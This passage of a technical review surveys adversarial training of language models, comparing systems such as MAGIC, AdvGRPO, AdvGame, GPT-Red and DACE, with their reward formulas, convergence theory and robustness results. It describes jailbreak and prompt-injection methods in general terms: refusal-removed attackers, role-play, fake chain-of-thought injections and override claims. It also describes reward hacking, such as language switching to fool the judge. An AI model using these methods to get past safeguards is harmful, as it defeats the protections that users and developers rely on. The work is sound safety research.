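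In the same example, if a validity check finds that one of the two successes broke the rules and sets its reward to 0, its advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and the other success's advantage rises to +2.65. A zero reward discourages cheating only when a legitimate attack in the same group scores higher. If no legitimate attack succeeds, every reward is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

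When updating the attacker in MAGIC, Wen and colleagues sample one defender response per attack. An attack that works half the time is therefore equally likely to receive +1.73 or −0.58 in a group like this one. When they update the defender, the attacker writes one attack and the defender responds several times. If all the responses earn the same reward, the defender learns nothing from that attack either.

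### Rewards for more than success

A reward of 0 or 1 gives no information about how close a failed attack came. AdvGRPO uses graded scores instead. A judge model, GPT-4.1, rates the defender's response from 0 to 10 on how well it serves the attacker's objective ($a$), how harmful its content is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack reward is

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

Because the formula multiplies by $a$, an irrelevant response earns nothing, however detailed it is. Oddly, though, a response that scores 10 for relevance and detail but 0 for harm still gives the attacker 0.5. How often this happens depends on how often the judge considers a harmless response relevant to a harmful objective.

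A second reward channel scores the attacker's prompt on whether it keeps to the objective, follows the assigned strategy and reads coherently. The score drops to zero if the prompt contains features such as code blocks or numbered lists, because these suggest that the attacker has started answering the harmful request itself, a common failure in training on longer conversations. For attackers that reason before writing, a third channel scores their private reasoning. Safety-trained models often recognised the task as adversarial and refused it in their reasoning, so this channel gives almost no reward unless the attacker commits to the task. One reasoning model began with a success rate close to zero and got past this refusal after about ten training steps.

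AdvGRPO gives the attack reward a weight of 1 and each of the other two channels a weight of 0.5. Simply adding the weighted rewards can leave a channel with almost no influence. Suppose that, in the group of eight, two attacks have an attack reward of 1 and the rest 0, while half the prompts score 0.7 for quality and half 0.6. After weighting, success is worth 1 point and the better quality score only 0.05. AdvGRPO avoids this by first dividing each channel by its own standard deviation within the group, a method known as GDPO. With the same weights, success is then worth 2.31 points and the better quality score 1. The attacker can also learn from a group in which every attack fails, but it learns to write prompts that the judge rates more highly, which may not make them any more successful. If the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 is just noise in the judge's scores, dividing by the standard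 deviation amplifies that noise too.

Paulus and colleagues avoid numerical scores in the main versions of AdvGame because, they argue, language models are better at choosing between two answers than at grading one. For each seed request, the attacker writes two rephrasings and the defender responds to each of them twice. A judge picks the better response to each attack. It then compares the two attacks using only those better responses, so an attack can't win just because the defender gave one unusually bad response. A rephrasing that changes the meaning of the request always loses to one that preserves it, and if both change it, the judge chooses at random.

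These choices feed into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the defender's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the defender becomes more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The attacker has the same kind of loss for its pair of attacks.

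Comparing pairs gives the attacker a signal even when both attacks fail, because one of the responses may have come closer to complying. If the responses don't really differ, that signal is noise. When Paulus and colleagues instead had the judge score each response separately and derived the preferences from those scores, the attack success rate against a Qwen defender on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They think separate scores are easier for the models to exploit, but that a better-designed reward might reduce the problem.

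### The defender's reward

AdvGRPO's defender earns $1-\mathcal{A}$ when it faces an attack. On a benign task it earns a helpfulness score $\mathcal{H}$, which is the product of the ratings for relevance and detail divided by 100. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the tasks in each batch are adversarial, the average reward is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{adv}}\big[1-\mathcal{A}\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[\mathcal{H}\big],$$

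with $\alpha=0.5$. A defender that refuses everything scores about 1 on the attacks and 0 on the benign tasks, for an average of 0.5. Since GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, a refusal on a benign task also loses to any helpful answer in its group. Another rule sets the reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in a response to an English request are non-Latin, because switching languages was an easy way to evade the judge.

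AdvGRPO passes benign requests to the defender unaltered. In Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame, the attacker disguises benign requests as well as harmful ones. This is harder for the defender and closer to the cases where models refuse too much. But the rewriting can change what a request means, so Liu and colleagues have a classifier label the rewritten prompt as harmful or benign, and use this label to decide whether the defender should have refused. The attacker gets a separate bonus if the label matches that of the original request. Even so, when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about half of its rewrites kept the original label.

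MAGIC bases the refusal reward on the original request. If the attacker turns a harmful request into an innocent one, a defender that sensibly answers it loses points for not refusing, and the attacker gains them. Wen and colleagues' reward has no term for preserving the request's meaning. The attacker's supervised training probably limits this drift, because it uses rewrites that are supposed to keep the original intent, but the attacker is still rewarded when drift occurs.

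The refusal problem is easier to solve for prompt injection, because the user's task is legitimate even during an attack. GPT-Red's defenders earn the reward for a good result only if they finish that task, so they can't earn it by refusing.

### Giving the attacker a head start

Developers often build the attacker from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests, and such a model may also refuse to write attacks. Liu and colleagues, and Paulus and colleagues in their Llama experiments, instead start from an "abliterated" model, one modified to remove its tendency to refuse. *Learning to Attack and Defend* indicates that removing refusals isn't enough to make a good attacker. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, 23.3% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1. The success rate was 22.5% for a version with its safety training removed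 and 79.1% for a version trained as an attacker.

Wen and colleagues teach MAGIC's attacker by example before reinforcement learning begins. They started with 440 harmful requests from a public benchmark, each rewritten using 20 strategies such as role-play and persuasion, for a total of 8,800 attacks. The benchmark had no explanations of how to get from one to the other, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the intermediate reasoning. They also had another model disguise 20,000 benign requests. The attacker then trains to reproduce these examples by minimising

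$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_A)}\big[\log \pi_A(y_A\mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the original request and $y_A$ the attack. Reinforcement learning follows, on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 benign requests. Wen and colleagues found that the attacker went on to combine strategies, for example by adding a translation to a role-play, though they also say its exploration depends heavily on this initial training.

It isn't clear that preparing the attacker with supervised training makes the defender safer. In MAGIC's comparison, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 19.8% of the time against the defender trained with a prepared attacker, and 8.0% of the time against the defender trained with an ordinary model as the attacker. But the first defender answered more of the benign requests, 96.8% compared with 87.6%. The supervised training seems to have improved the balance between safety and usefulness more than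 safety itself.

AdvGRPO uses a curriculum instead of examples. The attacker first trains alone for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1, sending one message per attempt. It then learns to attack over up to three turns, reading each reply before writing the next message. Each turn has its own reward, and the conversation ends early if the attack reward exceeds 0.9. Per-turn rewards show which message worked but undervalue preparation, because an innocent opening question that makes the third message succeed earns little reward itself. The prompt-quality channel partly compensates by judging the messages as a series, including how well they build on one another.

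According to *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the head start matters in joint training because the defender quickly dominates if both models begin untrained. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Without the curriculum, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the researchers ran each version only three times and the standard deviation without the curriculum was 16.9 points. The attackers in these joint runs had completed only the single-message stage, so the defenders had no practice against attacks that build up over a conversation.

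### When each side learns

The systems also differ in whether the two sides learn in turns or together.

| System | Models | When they learn | What the attacker can observe before its final attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Separate | In turns, with the other side frozen | Nothing in single-message training |
| AdvGRPO | Separate | In turns of ten steps | Earlier replies, in conversations |
| AdvGame | Separate | Together | Nothing |
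| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | Together | Nothing |
| GPT-Red | One attacker, several defenders | Together | The defender's responses to its drafts |
| RETA | Separate | The attacker first, then the defender | Nothing about the final defender |

Where the table lists "nothing", the attacker can still learn about the defender through its rewards during training, except in RETA, where the attacker never faces the defender that trains on its attacks.

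When the attacker and defender take turns training, each learns against a fixed opponent. Wen and colleagues use this method to approximate the equilibrium in their theorem. Each phase moves one side towards its best response but stops after a set number of steps, even if that side hasn't reached it. The length of the phases may not matter much. When AdvGRPO switched sides after every step instead of every ten, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 22.9% instead of 21.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

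Paulus and colleagues consider taking turns inefficient and potentially unstable, so AdvGame updates both models after each batch of games. Each model then learns against an opponent that keeps changing. To make those changes more gradual, they generate the attacks and responses with running averages of each model's recent weights. This is possible because DPO can learn from outputs that a slightly different model produced. Without the averaging, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Keeping the attacker fixed, except for teaching it the required format, raised the rate to 16.6%. In this system, stable training therefore mattered more than whether the attacker improved.

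Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for attacker and defender, with different instructions for each. In every step, the model writes attacks, responds to them and learns from both. Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to normalise the rewards separately for each role. Suppose the defender usually wins, with an average reward of +0.8 against the attacker's −0.8. If we pooled the rewards, the average would be zero, so even a mediocre response would get a positive advantage and a fairly good attack would get a negative one. With separate averages, each attack is compared only with other attacks, and each response only with other responses.

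Sharing weights between attacker and defender saves memory, but Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing objectives produce conflicting updates. Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk but consider it minimal, partly because the model sometimes began refusing to write attacks. Such refusals may be reassuring in a released model, but they also weaken the attacker during training. None of these papers isolates the effect of sharing weights. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam uses separate models and a different attacker reward, so either could explain a difference in results.

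GPT-Red trains one attacker against many defenders. When there was only one defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several models with different strengths rewards the attacker for learning what works on each. To test whether it does learn this, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried each attack that succeeded against one defender on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted them to particular models.

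### Training on stored attacks

The attacker and defender don't have to train at the same time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETA, a system that trains an attacker first and uses its attacks as a fixed training set. The attacker starts with supervised examples, as in MAGIC, and then trains with reinforcement learning against a frozen model that has no special defence. RETA saves every injection that succeeds.

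The defender trains only on the attacks in this set, so He and colleagues reward the attacker for variety as well as success. A language model summarises the strategy behind each new injection, for example pretending that the user's task is already finished. RETA then tries to describe that strategy as a combination of a few basic ones from a dictionary built from earlier attacks. The worse the description fits, the larger the bonus for variety. Every 50 steps, RETA rebuilds the dictionary to include successful attacks that the old one described poorly, so the attacker can't keep earning the bonus for the same idea. This method compares strategies rather than wording, but it relies on the language model to summarise them correctly.

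The defender then trains on the saved attacks. It is rewarded for rejecting the injected task, completing the user's task and reasoning about whether its next action follows from the user's request. The attacker doesn't adapt as the defender changes. This makes training simpler because the defender learns from a fixed set of problems, but it also limits the set to attacks that worked on the undefended model. If the defender develops a new weakness during training, the set won't include attacks designed to exploit it.

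OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in a similar way to train GPT-5.6, mixing them into the model's general reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues measured the success rates of a set of these attacks, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This makes the test harder but leaves the strongest attacks out of training. They also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding tasks from GPT-5.6's robustness training.

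GPT-Red had trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has included attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training its models since GPT-5.2. Across these releases, attacker and defender again take turns, but each turn produces a new model instead of lasting ten training steps.

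## Does the training converge, or do the two sides go round in circles?

No theorem guarantees that these training loops settle at an equilibrium. Even in one of the simplest zero-sum games, ordinary gradient steps make the two sides circle the equilibrium and gradually move away from it, and the known fixes require conditions that large neural networks don't meet. In published training runs, progress levels off, or the attacker settles on a few kinds of attack and leaves the defender little to learn from, more often than the two sides circle endlessly.

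### When training on the worst attack is enough

Danskin's theorem is the usual justification for updating the defender as if the worst attack were fixed. For a single situation with allowed attacks $A$, write the worst-case loss as $\varphi(\theta)=\max_{a\in A}L(\theta,a)$, and let $A^*(\theta)$ be the set of attacks that reach this maximum. Suppose that $A$ is closed and bounded, as any finite set of texts is, and that the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and varies continuously. Then the slope of $\varphi$ in a direction $d$ is

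$$\varphi'(\theta;d)=\max_{a\in A^*(\theta)} d^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,a).$$

If only one attack is worst, the gradient of $\varphi$ is the gradient of the loss on that attack. For a finite set of texts, this holds because an attack that is strictly worse than all the others is still the worst after any small enough change in $\theta$, so $\varphi$ still equals the loss on that attack.

Mądry and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that a step against the gradient of any one worst attack lowers the worst-case loss. This can fail when several attacks tie, as Latorre and colleagues pointed out in 2023 in an argument that *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts. Suppose attacks A and B both have a loss of 1, and that changing two of the defender's parameters by $u$ and $v$ gives

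$$L_A=1+2u+v,\qquad L_B=1-u+v.$$

A step of size 0.1 against A's gradient sets $u=-0.2$ and $v=-0.1$. The loss on A falls to 0.5, but the loss on B rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. A step of the same size against the average of the two gradients lowers the loss to 0.8 on A and 0.95 on B. The defender has to train on both attacks to lower the worst-case loss.

(The broader conclusion does hold for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) applies the theorem to an attacker that minimises a loss, where the slope is the smallest among the tied inputs and so can't exceed the slope for whichever one we pick. With a maximum, the inequality runs the other way.)

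The same example shows what happens if the attacker doesn't find the worst attack. Suppose the loss on B starts at 1.2 instead of 1, and the attacker only ever finds A. The update still halves the loss on A, so the training log shows an improvement, but the loss on B rises to 1.3. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can mislead the outer update in this way, and that people generally stop the inner search early. According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), training with PGD still works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

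Mądry and colleagues partly defend inexact search. If the attack found is the worst within some smaller set $S'$, the theorem applies to the game in which the attacker is confined to $S'$. For a learned attacker, $S'$ is roughly the set of attacks it currently tends to write. The defender then makes progress against that attacker, but not necessarily against the worst possible attack.

### A game that spirals

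Even exact gradients don't ensure that two learners converge. For example, in the game $f(x,y)=xy$, the defender chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the attacker chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, because when one player chooses zero, the other can't change $f$.

The earlier game with two attacks and two defences has the same form. If the defender uses defence A with probability $\tfrac12+x$ and the attacker uses attack B with probability $\tfrac12+y$, the defender's expected loss is $\tfrac12+2xy$.

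If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding these, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, 100 steps multiply the distance by $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$ and take the players round the equilibrium a little over one and a half times. With smaller steps, the players still spiral outward, but more slowly. With $\eta=0.01$, the same number of turns takes about 1,000 steps, and the distance grows by about 5%.

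Taking turns, as MAGIC and AdvGRPO do, stops the outward drift in this game. If the attacker responds to the defender's new $x$ instead of its old one, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ never changes, so the players stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium and don't converge to it.

### Averaging, slower updates and populations

The average of the players' past choices tends to be closer to the equilibrium than their latest choices. After 100 steps from $x=1$, $y=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, the average is about 0.26 from the equilibrium, while the latest choices are 1.64 away. In a zero-sum game where the loss is convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's, the averages approach an equilibrium if the choices and gradients are bounded and the developer uses smaller steps for longer runs. With a fixed step size and no bounds, the players in this example spiral outward so fast that their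 average eventually moves away from the equilibrium too.

Another approach is to update the defender much more slowly than the attacker. The attacker then stays close to its best response, and the defender approximately follows the gradient of the worst-case loss, as in Danskin's theorem. This works when the attacker has a single best response that shifts smoothly as the defender changes. Even then, if the worst-case loss isn't convex in the defender's parameters, the usual results guarantee only convergence to a point where the gradient of that loss is zero, and the defender at that point may not be the best one.

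The game $xy$ doesn't meet this condition, and unequal step sizes don't make it converge, because each step multiplies a suitably rescaled distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta_x\eta_y}$, which is still greater than 1. Penalizing the attacker does help. If we subtract $y^2/2$ from $f$, the attacker's best response becomes $y=x$, and 100 steps of size 0.1 reduce the players' distance from the equilibrium from 1 to less than 0.01. The penalties that AdvGame and other systems impose for moving away from a reference model could steady training in a similar way, although they generally move the equilibrium too.

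Population methods train each side against old opponents as well as the latest one. If each side in the game with two attacks and two defences trains only against the other's latest version, attack A leads to defence A, then attack B, then defence B, then attack A again. The double oracle method breaks this loop by keeping a list of attackers and a list of defenders. Each round, it works out the result of every pairing, finds the equilibrium mixture of the listed strategies, and adds each side's best response to the other's mixture. It stops when neither best response would do better than the current mixture. In a finite zero-sum game, this must end at an equilibrium, because every earlier round adds at least one new strategy, though in the worst case it has to add them all.

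For language models, the more useful effect of mixing attacks may be that it changes the best response. Against attack A alone, a defence that stops both attacks does no better than one that stops only A. Against a mixture, it does better than either specialised defence, so training on the mixture favours it if the model can learn it. Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, follow the same scheme but use reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses.

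### Which guarantees fail for large networks

All of these guarantees fail for the systems in question:

- **Danskin's theorem** needs the actual worst attack, and all of them when there are ties. Attackers that write text find some attack that works, and many different wordings may work about equally well.
- **Averaging** works on probabilities of choosing strategies, in which the expected loss is linear. The loss isn't linear in a network's weights, so a model with averaged weights needn't behave like the average of the models. A developer could keep every saved defender and pick one at random for each request, but that fails against repeated attempts, as in the game with two defences.
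- **Slower updates** need a best response that changes smoothly. A small change to a defender can block one attack completely and make an unrelated one the best available.
- **Double oracle** needs exact best responses. With reinforcement learning in their place, the stopping rule shows only that this particular search found nothing better.

The equilibrium theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC don't establish whether training converges, because they only describe a defender already at equilibrium. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether a given run is making progress.

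### Reading a cross-play matrix

The attack success rate during training is weak evidence of convergence because both sides are changing. A steady rate of 30% could mean that both are improving at the same pace, that both have stopped improving, or that they are cycling through the same few strategies. Developers can distinguish these cases with a cross-play matrix, for which they save versions of both models during training and test every saved attacker against every saved defender. If both sides are making lasting progress, later versions of each model do better against each fixed opponent. If they are cycling, some old attackers beat new defenders that should have learned to resist them.

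*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a matrix for a guardrail, a separate model that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. When the guardrail rejects an action, it gives a reason, which helps the agent recover but also helps the attacker decide what to try next. The attacker and guardrail each have a library of written advice, which another language model revises after reviewing their successes and failures. The models' weights stay fixed. The two sides took turns until each library had been revised four times, using 65 pairs of harmful and benign tasks. The attacker had five attempts at each harmful task and could learn from the earlier ones.

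Averaged over all the saved attackers, the attack success rate was 51.0% against the original guardrail, 36.5% after its first revision and 32.7% after its second. The remaining two revisions brought no further improvement, with averages between 32.7% and 37.5%. Meanwhile, each new attacker did better than its predecessor against the guardrail it had just trained on:

| Guardrail | Previous attacker's success rate | New attacker's success rate |
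|---|---|---|
| After one revision | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| After two revisions | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| After three revisions | 37.5% | 39.1% |

These gains are tiny. One task pair is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so they amount to one, three and one extra successes. Man and colleagues also measured all the results on the same 65 pairs they used for training, so the results show how the training went but don't estimate how the guardrail would do on new tasks.

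The matrix contains a hint of circling. The third attacker was the strongest against the first three guardrails, but the second attacker was the strongest against the guardrail after three revisions, even though two newer attackers were available. The ordering is uncertain with so few tasks, but it suggests that the newest attacker may not always be the hardest test.

Man and colleagues choose training opponents in the manner of policy-space response oracles. If $M_{ij}$ is the success rate of attacker $i$ against guardrail $j$, they give the saved attackers weights $x$ and the saved guardrails weights $y$ that solve

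$$\max_x\min_y\;x^{\top}My,$$

and mix in a small uniform component so that every old version has some chance of being chosen. They also trained a version that always faced the latest opponent. On 474 separate test scenarios, that version's attack success rate was 36.2%, compared with 31.1% for the full method. Training only against the original attacker gave 35.8%. So the choice of opponents mattered about as much as letting the attacker improve, but each figure comes from a single training run, and it isn't clear that a gap of five points would survive repetition.

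The guardrail they finally chose had been revised twice and had the lowest average and worst-case attack success rates in the matrix. *Learning to Attack and Defend* takes a similar approach to AdvGRPO, selecting the defender from the point where the attacker's reward stops rising. Beyond that point, according to the paper, neither side improves and the defender risks overfitting to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. We would expect such a plateau at an equilibrium, but it would also appear if both models had stopped finding anything new.

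### GPT-Red's training dynamics

Wallace and colleagues describe a healthier pattern in controlled experiments that preceded the full GPT-Red run. The attacker tried to make a smaller GPT-5-series model break instructions from its system or developer. The attack success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attacks, such as messages claiming to override the system's instructions, and later found more complex ones, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

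Dips and recoveries could also come from a cycle in which old attacks return, but two other results make that less likely. When the researchers tested saved attackers against saved defenders, later attackers were almost always better at breaking defenders from every stage of training, so they hadn't lost old skills while learning new ones. The defender's robustness on separate tests also rose fairly steadily, which would be surprising if it kept losing what it had learned. Both results are plots from one family of tasks, without repeated runs, and an average over many attacks could hide the return of a few.

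Attackers trained against a fixed defender were more likely to narrow to a few strategies than attackers whose defender was also learning, and they did worse against other defenders than against the one they trained against. Wallace and colleagues mention this result without showing the data. Attackers still collapsed in some runs where the single defender was learning too, so the team trained them against many defenders. The paper doesn't report how often the collapse happened or how many defenders are enough to prevent it.

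### Why attackers narrow

An attacker rewarded only for success is likely to narrow its range of attacks against a fixed defender, because it can't do better than to use its most successful attack every time. Varying its attacks increases its reward only if the defender changes, if the best attack differs from one situation to another, or if the reward includes something besides success.

Tava tested this on open models in two studies, both using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker and the much smaller Phi-4-mini as the defender. The attacker's only reward was success. To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the average distance $d_b$ between attacks written for the same harmful request $b$. Attack diversity retention after $u$ updates is

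$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

so a value of 0.6 means that the attacks have kept 60% of their original spread.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained attacker and defender together in three runs. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the runs retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their starting diversity. Diversity didn't fall steadily, and in two of the runs it first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level. Tava decided when to stop after seeing that diversity had fallen, which weakens the formal statistics, but the three runs agree closely.

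The range of attacks may have narrowed because the defender adapted, leaving fewer attacks that still worked. To test this, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared joint training with training against a frozen defender, and with joint training with the attacker's learning rate halved.

| Training | Diversity retention after 12 attacker updates | After 24 | Attacks that succeed against the original defender after 24 |
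|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Both learn, attacker at half rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

Attack diversity fell below 0.75 at update 10 against the frozen defender and at update 16 against the learning defender, and it ended at about the same level in both versions. So in this set-up, a learning defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. By the last few updates, more than 80% of the attacks against the learning defender began with the same four words.

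Tava traces the cause to the reward. In all 72 attacker updates of the earlier study, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. New attacks that resembled a previous success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other new attacks, with or without a defender update in between. GRPO makes successful attacks more likely, so each round of training starts from a somewhat narrower set of attacks. This explanation fits the records, but Tava didn't change the reward to test it.

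Each version ran only once, so the differences between versions are less certain than the narrowing itself. The jointly trained and frozen versions had identical settings for the first two updates, before the defender was first trained, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16. Part of the measured narrowing comes from the attacks getting longer. Adjusting for length raises the final figures to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84, in the order of the table.

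The defender in these experiments was also weak. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimisation steps, and 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded in the last few rounds, so the attacker had no incentive to change strategy. A defender that learned faster might force it to change, as seems to have happened in GPT-Red's experiments, but the single-defender collapses there suggest that this isn't reliable.

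### What DACE changes

If rewarding only success leads attackers to use a narrow range of attacks, one remedy is to reward variety directly. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines such a reward with a memory of old attacks, and precisely defines the two failures it is meant to prevent.

They divide attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. The entropy of the attacker's distribution over the cells measures how evenly its attacks are spread. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\log 120$, gives a ratio that is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every attack falls in one cell. Strategy collapse occurs when this ratio falls below a chosen threshold, with most of the probability in a few cells.

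Defender forgetting concerns the attacks $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ that the attacker wrote at step $t_0$ and that succeeded at the time. Yu and colleagues replay them against the defender at a later step $t$ and compute

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(a)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(a)\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{ASR}_t(a)$ is the probability that attack $a$ succeeds against the defender at step $t$. The defender has forgotten if $F$ exceeds a small tolerance.

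This definition misses an important kind of forgetting, in which the defender learns to stop an attack and then loses the ability. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time in round 1, never works in round 5, and works 70% of the time in round 10. Comparing round 10 with round 1 gives −0.1, which counts as an improvement, and the comparison with round 5 leaves the attack out because it wasn't succeeding then. A cross-play matrix that includes the round-1 attacker could reveal the relapse.

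DACE keeps an archive of successful attacks and gives the attacker a bonus for adding to its sparser cells. The bonus is the increase in the archive's entropy from adding the new attack, divided by the largest increase any single attack could have produced. Suppose there were four cells, containing 6, 2, 1 and 1 attacks. A new attack in either of the last two cells would earn 1, an attack in the second would earn 0.40, and an attack in the first would earn nothing. Without the division, the bonus would shrink as training went on, because one more attack hardly changes the entropy of a large archive. Successful attacks get the full bonus and failed ones get half, so the attacker has something to learn from even when nothing succeeds.

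The defender trains on a mixture of new attacks and attacks from the archive. For each stored attack, DACE counts $s$ successes and $f$ failures, and represents its current danger by a Beta distribution with mean $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. It draws a random value from each distribution and replays the attacks with the highest values. This favours attacks known to be dangerous but sometimes retests uncertain ones. By default, the counts shrink by 10% each round, because old results become less informative as the defender changes.

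DACE removes an attack from its archive once the attack has had enough trials and its estimated danger is below 0.45. Under the default settings, a newly stored attack can be removed after two refusals. The archive therefore mostly holds attacks that still work. This gives less protection against the defender becoming vulnerable again to attacks it had learned to stop, unless the attacker finds them again.

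Yu and colleagues compare DACE with MAGIC. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the cells and MAGIC's covered 46%. But the entropy, which the paper uses to measure collapse, hardly differed. It was 3.46 for DACE and 3.38 for MAGIC, out of a possible 4.79 (72% and 71% of the maximum), so DACE's recent attacks were almost as concentrated as MAGIC's. The archive was spread much more evenly, with entropy at 90% of the maximum. The labels aren't quite comparable, because DACE's attacker declares its own strategy, while the researchers had to label MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

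MAGIC's and DACE's attackers differ most clearly in how well they do against models they didn't train with. Yu and colleagues tested them on four such models. Between steps 150 and 300, the average success rate of MAGIC's attacker fell from 43.9% to 14.3%, well below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker, while that of DACE's attacker rose from 63.5% to 67.7%. MAGIC's attacker had lost general ability as training continued, so its low success rate against its own defender, 3.8%, is weak evidence that the defender is robust.

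In DACE's cross-play matrix, later attackers do better against every saved defender, and later defenders do better against every saved attacker. Attackers from earlier rounds succeed at most 1.88% of the time against later defenders, so the saved versions show no sign of circling. The comparison with MAGIC changes the diversity reward and the replay pool together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The matrix's 120 cells cover only single-message attacks. When Yu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender with attacks spread over a conversation, allowing ten strategies per harmful request, at least one strategy succeeded for 79.1% of the requests, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC and 94.9% before any of this training.

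## How much robustness has this training given language models?

Training against learned attackers has made language models much harder to break with attacks like those they were trained on. The improvement is smaller against new kinds of attack, and smallest against attacks spread over a conversation. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red, has the most extensive results, but they all come from OpenAI. The developers of the smaller systems also ran most of their own tests.

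### GPT-5.6 on attacks it hadn't seen

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on indirect prompt injections they had kept out of its training: the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one whole dataset from each broad area such as web search, and everything in agentic coding. The stronger attacks are the most similar to the training data, and the agentic coding attacks are the least similar. During training, the share of these attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% in every group and reached 89% in the best one.

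These percentages could understate or overstate the effect of robustness training. Wallace and colleagues point out that wrong labels, ambiguous tasks and noisy grading can prevent any model from scoring 100%, so the true figures may be somewhat better. But the test attacks had already succeeded against other models, and many of GPT-Red's attacks don't transfer, so some would probably fail against any new model, even one with no robustness training. The rise in scores during training is better evidence of its effect than the final level, although GPT-5.6 was learning many other things at the same time.

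Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resisted direct prompt injection better than GPT-5.1 on all six benchmarks they used. Trained attackers had produced most of the attacks in five of them. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people try to get past a model's password protection. The largest reported gain was on fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

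An early version of GPT-Red had already found this type of attack, so GPT-5.6 had probably been trained on examples of it. The result shows that training can almost eliminate a known weakness, but it is less informative about weaknesses that GPT-Red never found.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the best production model of four months earlier. It also scored above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks for browsing and developer tools, and failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

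Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red's precursors were first used in training for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's announcement says GPT-5.3. GPT-5.1 came before both, so it is a reasonable baseline. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than their robustness training, and OpenAI has published no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from those attacks and how much from a generally more capable model.

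### GPT-Red against people, and against the finished model

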